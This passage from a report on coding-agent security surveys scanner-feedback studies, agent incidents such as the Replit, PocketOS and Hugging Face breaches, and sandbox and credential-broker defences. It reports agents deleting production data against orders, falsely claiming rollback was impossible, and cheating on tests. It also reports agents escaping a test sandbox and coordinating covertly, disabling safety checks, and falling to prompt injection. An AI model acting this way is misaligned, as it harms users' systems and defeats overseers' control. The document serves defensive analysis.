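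*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback over five rounds of repair and scored the results with separate tests that none of the feedback tools could access. The paper's own system, FALCON, writes small attack scripts, runs them against the new code and judges the recorded behaviour. The table shows progress in percentage points, as measured by each tool and by the separate tests.

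| Study | Feedback | Coding model | Gain on the tool's own measure | Gain in working, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | Semgrep alerts | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 47.0 | 11.9 |
| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | Semgrep alerts | Qwen2.5-72B | 25.1 | −4.1 |
| Le and colleagues | CodeQL findings | GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Le and colleagues | a model judging the source code | GPT-5.4-mini | 16.0 | 0 |
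| Le and colleagues | a model's tests with expected outputs | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.8 | −1.7 |
| Le and colleagues | FALCON | GPT-5.4-mini | 33.3 | 25.2 |

An agent can satisfy a check without making the program safer, so a vendor's count of cleared findings is weak evidence of security. *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback* (Sriram, Pandita and colleagues, 2026) reports 96% fewer vulnerabilities in code from a small, older model. CodeQL was part of the feedback loop, so a result that large also needs confirming with tests outside the loop.

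FALCON's advantage is plausible, because deciding whether one recorded run did something unsafe is easier than predicting every possible run from source code. But its designers ran the comparison themselves, and the gain was smaller on realistic work. On 186 tasks in full Python repositories, averaged over Claude Code and two other harnesses, FALCON raised the share of patches that passed the security tests by three to five percentage points. With GPT-5.4, the share rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, with no loss of functionality.

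### Flaws that build up over revisions

Agents revise code repeatedly, and each revision can add or remove a defence. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed code through ten revisions and found that vulnerabilities accumulated, faster in later rounds, even with prompts to improve security.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, repeated the exercise with 24 small programs that started out with their defences in place. After ten revisions by GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences had more Semgrep alerts than at the start. The share was highest, at 52.8%, when the requests were for new features, and was 28.6% even when they were to harden security. In a separate test of three other models, between 4.2% and 10.5% of sequences got worse. That test counted only critical and high-severity alerts, while the GPT-4o figures include alerts of every severity,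 so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

They then rejected every revision that added a Semgrep alert. No sequence ended with more serious alerts than it started with, but a separate reviewer model found hidden weakening of security in 20.8% of sequences, compared with 12.5% without the check. In one case, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input. No rule matched because the database query was still safe, and arguably the program had lost only a second layer of protection. Another case was plainly harmful because the model responded to a request for an administrator shortcut by creating a path around the permission check.

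Chen and colleagues suspect that a clean scan leads a model to make bolder changes, but the evidence is thin. With 96 sequences per model, the gap is about eight sequences, and the rate of hidden weakening when the scanner was combined with functional tests was 12.5%, the same as with no check. The safer conclusion is that the scanner did not reduce hidden weakening. Their remedy, which marks security-critical code and rejects revisions that remove it, cut the rate to 2.1%, but the model then completed only 77% of the requested revisions.

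### More code than people can review

Teams usually rely on human reviewers to catch what a scanner misses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked human review at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

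The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became thinner, as the share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, so the number with a human comment still rose by roughly two-thirds, but the number without one roughly quadrupled.

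The share of code changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some reassurance about ordinary bugs. It is weak evidence about security, because developers won't reverse a database command that is vulnerable to injection until someone notices the flaw. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so other firms may see smaller effects.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how often people review AI-assisted code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without explicit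 review.

Reviewers' time also limits the new scanning products, and every false alarm uses up some of it. Anthropic's tool applies no patch without a developer's approval, and OpenAI now describes patching, rather than finding flaws, as the bottleneck.

### The command that leaves no code

No amount of scanning or reviewing the submitted code would have saved the shop's database, because the reset was a command that never appeared in that code. Guardian's hook runs when the agent writes a file, so the reset would not have triggered it.

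Guardian looks for credentials in files the agent writes, so it would probably have missed the forgotten production token, which the developer had added months earlier. A pipeline scan of the project's history could have caught it, but only if the developer had committed the configuration file to the repository. If the file existed only on the developer's machine, the code scanners would have missed the token, and the agent could still use it.

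## 2025 onward: agents damage live systems

Commands like the shop's reset became a practical risk in 2025, when the large AI companies put agents into developers' terminals. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February, OpenAI released a command-line Codex in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. Agents could reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic had published in late 2024. Users could also let agents work unattended. One Claude Code setting turns off every permission prompt, though Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted large parts of a Windows system drive during a session its user had left alone for about 40 minutes.

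### Three incidents in the summer of 2025

Replit is a platform where a user describes an application and an agent builds and runs it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out and had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze. The agent had write access to the live database. It deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which relied on Lemkin's posts. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, with nothing in the platform to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". He added that backups existed, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

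The agent reported that a rollback was impossible. According to the blogger Vanlightly, Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes, and it treated parts of Lemkin's account as open questions. Much of the coverage quoted a message in which the agent appeared to confess to "a catastrophic error in judgment". Such a message is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates it afterwards from the conversation, and this agent's statement about the rollback was false.

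Also in July, an attacker added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code whose source code is public. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker used a token in the project's build configuration that had too many permissions. Amazon's release process then automatically shipped the code in version 1.84.0. The code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The aim was to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025). A syntax error stopped the call. AWS found no changes to customers' systems, revoked the token and released a clean version.

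Accounts differ on how the attacker got in. BeyondMachines, a security news site, blames a process that apparently accepted pull requests from strangers with little control. Both explanations could be true if a pull request gave the attacker the token, but AWS's bulletin doesn't include that step. The attacker contacted the news outlet 404 Media and said the aim was to expose Amazon's "AI security theater".

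The third incident, which did real damage, involved Nx, a tool for managing large codebases with over 3.5 million downloads a week according to The Hacker News (2025). On 26 August attackers published malicious versions, which stayed online for just over five hours. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) describes code that searched a machine for credentials and posted them to a repository under the victim's own GitHub account. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls it the first documented malware to use AI command-line tools to search for and steal data. The attackers used whichever agents the developer had already installed, and those normally run with the developer's own access.

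An Nx extension for Visual Studio Code installed the malicious versions automatically, so some victims had not chosen to install the package. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* lists access tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets among the losses. Two days later, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, attackers logged in with stolen tokens and made some victims' private repositories public. Owners can replace leaked keys, but neither new keys nor backups undo the exposure of data that attackers have already seen. The Nx team responded by requiring two-factor authentication for all its packages and team approval before outside contributors' code could run in its build pipeline. How much the AI tools added to the theft is unclear, because the malware also searched for files on its own.

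### Deletions with no attacker

In December 2025 engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised in February 2026. Amazon told Reuters that the cause was "user error - specifically misconfigured access controls - not AI", as The Decoder reports, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. The outage affected one cost-reporting service in one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon also calls the Financial Times's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

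The Financial Times and Amazon accounts of the December outage are compatible. The Financial Times describes how the agent came to attempt the deletion. Amazon concedes that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which made the deletion possible, and it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

Alexey Grigorev lost a live system in early 2026 while using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. Grigorev wanted the new site to share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, a course platform. The agent advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware, but Grigorev thought separate setups weren't worth the trouble. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy a whole installation with one command. Fortune (2026) reports that because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, Terraform could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were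 safe to remove. A routine clean-up command therefore deleted the live network, services and database, which held years of course records, along with the recovery snapshots. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, accepts the blame in the title of *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which describes how the database was recovered.

The best-documented deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. An agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production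 database. PocketOS had instructed the agent in writing not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked.

Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that its setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create. Users who deleted a volume from Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too.

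PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that the incident also deleted the backups and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway says the backups only looked unavailable to the customer, and that it also keeps disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. The two companies still divide the blame differently. Crane stressed that Railway let one request delete a database and its backups. Abdelwahab concedes Railway's design faults but puts more weight on the agent's loose interpretation of its task.

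In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Antipov's summary presents the case as a lesson in the danger of unlimited permissions. Madden mentions an agent that went from a warning about a database's structure to dropping 87 tables, which may be the same event. In a less certain case from September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). The reported cause was mishandled Windows junctions, which are folders that point to another location (SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*).

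### An OpenAI test becomes a break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious event of 2026 began in a sandbox where OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which models must find and exploit flaws in software. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server that was connected to the internet. OpenAI had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

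Agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server and used it to reach the internet. They also used it as a message board, although they were supposed to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main reason was that they were trying to cheat by looking up the test's solutions. That search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 10 to 12 July they collected credentials exposed online, exploited more unknown flaws, and gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

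Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and rebuilt the compromised machines. OpenAI later added that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

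Most of the agents already had the answer they needed before they attacked Hugging Face. Some had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer, so they kept looking for the intended solution. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

OpenAI listed many missing controls. It had not run on these evaluations the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's production harness and standing instructions. Both figures are OpenAI's own estimates, made after the event. Staff also missed a warning. One internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the staff who handled a related outage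 in July did not know what it meant. For Hugging Face's side of the incident, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar measures, including least privilege and credentials that expire quickly.

In July OpenAI explained the agents' behaviour by describing the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In August it reported that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access that might be useful to the group. It also found that training had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have contributed to the agents' behaviour, but it has not established how much. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

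### Sorting the cases by cause

Anthropic's internal log shows the same kind of behaviour in ordinary work. Besides the deleted branches, it records an agent uploading an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and attempts to run migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager models. In another case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. When a deployment failed a safety check, an agent retried it with the check turned off. None of these cases involved an attacker. Anthropic does not report how much damage they did, but the log is useful because it includes small failures that would not have made the news.

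The table sorts the main public cases in the same way. It uses Anthropic's distinction between overeager actions and honest mistakes.

| Event | Most likely cause | Main missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | overeager action | separation of development from production |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | attacker | a narrower build token, review before release |
| Nx, August 2025 | attacker | stricter publishing rules, limits on what installed agents can read |
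| Kiro, December 2025 | overeager action or honest mistake | narrower permissions, a second person's approval |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | honest mistake | separate infrastructure, backups out of the agent's reach |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | overeager action | a narrower token, delayed deletion |
| Database in Antipov's report, July 2026 | honest mistake | limited permissions, complete backups |
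| Hugging Face, July 2026 | overeager action | stronger isolation, monitoring |

Some of these labels are debatable. The PocketOS agent used a credential it happened to find, which is typical overeager behaviour, but it may also have misjudged what the volume contained. In the Amazon Q and Nx attacks, the hostile instructions came from malicious code already on the developer's machine, so these were not prompt injections in the usual sense. A filter on the web pages and files an agent reads would not necessarily have caught them.

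No outsider directed the agents in the Hugging Face incident, and they started out pursuing the task they had been given. The word "overeager" fits them in that respect, but it understates what happened. Some of their messages had much the same effect as a prompt injection. For example, one agent noted in its written reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

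### Why the cases give no rate

These cases show what can happen, but not how often it does. The expected number of public incidents is roughly

$$N = s \times h \times q$$

where $s$ is the number of agent sessions, $h$ the probability that a session causes harm, and $q$ the probability that a harmful session becomes public. Only $N$ is visible. Ten public incidents could come from ten thousand sessions or ten billion.

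Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security vendor Cyera, collected 7,246 public reports and found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved. Only 27 dated from January to November 2025, and the count jumped that December. They attribute the jump to agents' new freedom to act unattended, not to smarter models. That freedom would raise $h$, but wider use of agents would raise $s$, and the publicity after Replit may have raised $q$. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

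The counts are rough. Halamish and Tokarev's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 instead of 188, so either some cases appear twice or the totals are wrong. They count 65 deletions in the text and 69 in a chart. Their collection also includes robotaxis and customer service chatbots, and they acknowledge that it favours dramatic cases. Incident databases can also preserve early errors. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Unlike a collection of news reports, a survey of companies has a known number of respondents.

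### From code to actions

Even without knowing how often such incidents happen, a company can see that code scanning would have missed the deletions and the shop's reset. Scanning could have helped more against the Amazon Q and Nx attacks, since both began with malicious code in a published package. But this comparison somewhat understates the value of scanning, because a deleted database gets noticed within minutes, while a vulnerability in AI-written code may cause a breach months later that nobody traces to an agent.

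After these incidents, companies mostly limited what agents could access or do. Railway delayed deletions, Amazon required a second person's approval, and OpenAI began building more isolated sandboxes. Security guidance has been slower to adapt. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that all seven failure modes Microsoft added in 2026 to its guide to agent failures assume an attacker. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, now lists "Rogue Agents" among its top ten risks for agents, a category that covers harmful behaviour without an attacker's control. Cyera sells protection against such incidents, but its criticism fits the cases here.

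Amazon objects that misconfigured access can cause an outage with any developer tool, and Madden similarly blames these disasters on tools, not agents. Both have a point about the remedy, since narrower permissions would also protect against a careless engineer. But agents change how dangerous a given permission is. Railway had designed its programming interface for deployment scripts, whose steps a person had written in advance, but at PocketOS it accepted a deletion that no person had planned.

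## Late 2025 onward: sandboxes, network limits and credential brokers

The agent at PocketOS ran a destructive command despite a written instruction not to. A token without delete permission would have blocked the command, whatever the model's output. From late 2025, the makers of coding agents and several outside developers built more limits like this into the environments where agents run.

Lists of forbidden commands are a weaker alternative. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) mention reports of agents that got around a ban on the git command by running git through a Python script. They think the same workaround would work for almost any command. Checking what a program does is safer than checking its name. An operating system can do this because programs can open files and network connections only through its core,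 the kernel, which can block them.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* announced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. OpenAI's Codex also has a sandbox. NVIDIA's open-source OpenShell runs agents from various makers within limits it sets. Vyskočil and colleagues at a German research centre developed Terok for the same purpose.

### Files and processes

Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands the model issues and every program they start. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which starts a program with a restricted view of the file system. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, which checks a program's requests against a profile of permitted actions. Anthropic says that on both systems a command can write files only inside the project folder. Codex uses the same two mechanisms and, according to OpenAI, also makes a few folders inside the project read-only, including .git, which holds the project's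 history.

These defaults restrict writing far more than reading. Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine, and Claude Code's sandbox also allows reads, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A stray command therefore can't delete the developer's other projects, but it can still open a private key in the home directory. OpenAI notes that Codex users can prevent such reads by marking chosen files as unreadable.

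OpenShell does the opposite and blocks file access by default. It uses Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts a process to reading and writing only the paths on a list. In a sample policy from NVIDIA, the agent can read system folders but can write only to its working folder, temporary files and /dev/null, a device that discards whatever is written to it.

Windows had no ready equivalent, and in September 2025 Codex had no Windows sandbox. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why OpenAI rejected the built-in options. AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but an agent may call any shell, compiler or package manager. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so it can't work directly on the developer's files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.

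OpenAI's engineers instead created an artificial identity called "sandbox-write" and gave it write access to the project folder. Codex runs each command under a restricted token, so Windows checks every write twice. The user account must have permission, and so must at least one identity on a short list that includes sandbox-write. A command that tries to change the developer's other files passes the first check but normally fails the second.

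To keep the agent from removing its file rules or getting another program to act for it, OpenShell runs the agent under an account without administrator rights and adds seccomp, a Linux filter that blocks chosen requests to the kernel. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists the blocked requests, which include attaching new file systems and inspecting the memory of other processes. OpenShell prepares the network first because that step needs administrator rights. It then gives up those rights, applies Landlock, and installs the final filter before the agent starts.

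By default, if the kernel is too old for Landlock, OpenShell starts the sandbox without the file restrictions and records a serious warning. An administrator can configure it to refuse to start instead. The Linux sandbox in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) always refuses to start in this case, which is inconvenient on older machines but prevents users from relying on restrictions that aren't in place.

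### Network access

An agent that can read a private key and reach the internet can leak the key, so file limits need egress control, which restricts the network destinations a program can reach. Conversely, Anthropic argues that an agent with no file restrictions could tamper with its sandbox and regain network access.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks direct network connections and leaves only a channel to a proxy, an intermediary program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested domain against a list and prompts the user about new ones. OpenShell puts the agent in a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes a separate network. The only route out of that network leads to OpenShell's proxy, so a program can't bypass the proxy by ignoring its proxy settings.

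Codex's first Windows prototype lacked such a barrier. It set the usual proxy settings to a dead address and placed fake versions of some network tools ahead of the real ones. That stopped ordinary tools, but any program that opened its own connection could ignore the settings, and Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". The later version creates two extra Windows accounts. Commands without network permission run under one of them, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from that account. However, setting this up requires administrator rights.

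Network limits also help when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, during an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. A filter for hostile text in files or web pages could not catch the instruction, because it came from the user. Blocking the connection or making the credentials unreadable would have prevented the theft.

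Companies still have to decide which destinations to allow. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets the agent reach OpenAI domains and a Microsoft login page, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin and requires approval for unfamiliar domains (OpenAI, 2026). Web searches return pages that OpenAI has already stored, so the agent has less contact with live pages that an attacker might control.

Allowing an agent to contact a domain can permit more than intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's service to work. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Cowork upload a user's files through that service to an attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because the address was permitted. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's token, and now treats allowing a domain as allowing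 every function available there.

This case also weakens Anthropic's October 2025 claim that sandboxing fully isolates even a successful prompt injection. Cowork is a different product with stronger isolation than Claude Code, but data still left through a permitted route.

A proxy can apply narrower rules if it reads the requests. In one example from NVIDIA, the download tool curl can fetch information from GitHub's API but can't change anything there. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to enforce this, so OpenShell makes programs in the sandbox trust its own certificate.

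OpenShell inspects requests this closely only where the policy enables it. Even then, by default it logs requests that violate the policy but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting with logging because a badly written rule could interrupt legitimate work. That is sensible for a trial period, but if an administrator forgets to switch to blocking, OpenShell will keep letting those requests through.

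### Credentials the agent can use but not read

An agent usually needs at least one secret, the key that identifies its user to the model provider. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that this key must stay hidden from the software that needs it. A credential broker solves this by holding the key outside the sandbox and adding it to the agent's requests.

NVIDIA's *Providers* explains how the broker in OpenShell works. The agent finds a meaningless placeholder where the key would normally be and puts it in a request. The proxy checks that the network policy allows this program to contact this destination. It then checks separately that the credential belongs with that destination. If both checks pass, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

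Suppose instructions in a README lead the agent to send its GitHub token to another site. The proxy blocks the request even if the network policy allows that site, because OpenShell's GitHub profile restricts the token to two GitHub addresses. An attacker who obtained the placeholder some other way could not log in with it. OpenShell can also request temporary credentials from AWS, which limits how long a stolen credential would work.

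Other products keep credentials away from agents in simpler ways. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available to the set-up script that installs the project's packages, then removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code sends all git traffic through a proxy that holds the real GitHub credential. Among other things, the proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the branch its user configured, a check that would have prevented some of the branch deletions in Anthropic's incident log.

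Terok goes further and gives the agent no access to the shared repository. The agent works on a local copy, where it can freely commit, merge and delete branches. A person then decides which changes to forward. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this review takes effort, especially if an agent has hidden something in the code, but the person reviews a finished result instead of every step.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

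Developers can apply these limits to ordinary processes or run the agent in a more isolated environment. A container gives a program its own files and network but shares the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng, except the figure for full virtual machines, which comes from *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025).

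| Environment | Isolation | Start-up time | Upkeep | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | rules in the shared kernel | 6 to 30 ms | uses the developer's own tools, but each operating system needs its own design | Claude Code, Codex |
| Container | separate files and network, shared kernel | about 300 ms | someone must build and update an image with all the tools | Terok, OpenShell |
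| Container with gVisor | a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles requests | about 200 ms | as for containers, and some build tools may not work | code execution in Anthropic's claude.ai |
| MicroVM | its own small kernel | about 100 ms | an image, and a computer that supports virtualisation | Docker Sandboxes, options in Terok and OpenShell |
| Full virtual machine | its own kernel and operating system | often tens of seconds | a second operating system to maintain | Claude Cowork |

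The 6 ms figure is for Sandlock itself, and Wang works for the company that develops it. Start-up time matters mainly if the harness creates a new environment for every command. An agent that runs 200 commands would wait about 1.2 seconds in total with Sandlock and a minute with Docker containers. Terok creates one container for the whole task, so the delay occurs only once.

A separate kernel isolates an agent more strongly because a flaw in the computer's main kernel is harder for the agent to reach. Prasakis (2026), who built a microVM sandbox for macOS, explains in *SideKernel* that an agent in a microVM would have to break out through the software that runs the virtual machine. Cloud companies use the same design to run code from strangers. Prasakis is more cautious about comparing microVMs with Seatbelt, because the comparison depends on which attacks one wants to stop.

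In most of the 2025 and 2026 incidents that involved no attacker, the type of isolation mattered less than the access people had granted. An agent with a valid token could delete a database without exploiting a kernel flaw. The exception was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to get out of their test environment.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that capable. It runs the agent in one virtual machine and OpenShell's policy checks, credentials and logs in another, and the processor's hardware keeps the two apart. An agent that took over its entire virtual machine would still face the same network rules. On a development board, this design cut data throughput by 51% to 70% compared with running both parts in one machine, but the researchers expect the effect on typical agent tasks to be limited.

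Stronger isolation also made Claude Cowork harder to run. At first the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent could not respond. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out and kept only code execution inside. Companies' security software cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to collect its logs afterwards.

A sandbox's security depends on the programs outside it as well as on the sandbox itself. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that researchers had found weaknesses where trusted programs outside a sandbox use an agent's output. In May, Anthropic had described separate flaws in Claude Code, which acted on some project settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement. Anthropic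 has generally found that established tools such as gVisor held up and that the failures were in parts its own engineers had added.

### Convenience and adoption

Anthropic reports that in its internal use, the Claude Code sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The harness no longer has to request approval for commands that can only affect the project folder and approved network destinations.

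The 84% reduction in prompts measures convenience, not harm prevented. Turning off every prompt without adding a sandbox would reduce prompts by 100% and make the agent more dangerous. To measure protection, Anthropic would have to count the harmful actions agents attempted and report how many the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts might lead people to read the remaining ones more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure that either.

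Convenience still affects security, because a sandbox protects only the people who use it. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and does not treat the result as representative. Their complaints included difficulty sharing files with the sandbox and having to set up their tools and logins again. People may also turn a sandbox off if it makes the agent fail at ordinary tasks.

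Some products have few protections to switch on. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of 11 agents as of July 2026 and judged Codex's sandbox the most serious investment among them. Mistral Vibe had no sandbox, and OpenCode relied on permission rules without operating-system isolation. The programmer Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely explain their products thoroughly enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them, but praises Anthropic's May account as an exception.

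### A policy for the migration task

The online shop's agent needs to edit the migration, test it on the scratch database and perhaps install a package. The following policy, which uses OpenShell's mechanisms, gives it that access and little else. The scratch database runs inside the sandbox, so the tests need no outside connection.

| Layer | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | write to the project and temporary folders, read system files, no access to anything else | Landlock |
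| Processes | no administrator rights, no attaching of file systems, no inspection of other processes | a restricted user account and seccomp |
| Network | the model provider, and one package registry for downloads only | a network namespace and the proxy |
| Credentials | a placeholder for the model provider's key, a password for the scratch database, no production token | the broker, and the developer who removes the token |

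If the configuration file that holds the production token is in the project folder, the file rule gives the agent access to the token. The developer has to put the scratch database's address in that file and store the production token somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the deployment system. A reset outside the test suite will then empty only the scratch database.

Suppose the agent tries to free disk space by running a command that would delete the developer's home directory. The Landlock rules don't list that directory, so the kernel refuses, and the developer's files outside the project survive. The project's files don't have this protection, because the agent needs to change them.

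In another session, a package's README contains instructions for the agent to send the configuration file to an unknown host. The proxy has no rule for that host, so it refuses the connection. Even if an overly broad rule had allowed it, the file would no longer contain the production token. The registry rule permits only downloads because uploads could be used to publish the shop's code. A malicious package could still be downloaded, but its code would run under the same limits as the agent.

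The policy offers much less protection once the agent has a legitimate reason to access the production database. Suppose the repaired migration fails for some real customers, and the developer asks the agent to investigate, adds the production database to the allowed destinations and supplies a password with full rights. The agent again mistakes production for the scratch database and runs the reset, which deletes the customer data. Every layer works as designed, but none stops the command. It changes no forbidden file on the developer's machine, the proxy allows the connection, and the database accepts the password.

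A broker would not have helped. OpenShell's broker handles web requests, and most databases use their own protocols, so it could not even have hidden this password. Even if a service accepts web requests, a broker will attach the credential to a deletion if the policy allows it. Abdollahi and colleagues state the same limit for Airlock, whose guarantees exclude misuse of remote services the agent may use.

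A narrower credential would prevent the deletion. The shop can use the database's own permissions to create an account that can only read the customer table. The agent can then still investigate the failure, but when it runs the reset, the database will reject the command. Anthropic likewise notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can write to production.

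A read-only rule in the proxy is a less reliable substitute. It works if the type of web request shows whether it will change anything. NVIDIA warns that some interfaces put the destructive instruction in the body of a request, so the proxy has to interpret the body as well. The service that holds the data can better enforce the limit, if it offers narrow enough credentials.

The agent does not need write access to production, even when the migration is ready. A person can review the migration file and let the deployment system apply it with a separate credential. The reviewer may still miss a mistake, but the agent can no longer apply a faulty migration to production without review.

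### Backups and rollback

Some tasks require an agent to change or delete real data. Permission to delete old records, for instance, usually doesn't prevent the agent from deleting the wrong ones, so the remaining protection is a way to undo the action.

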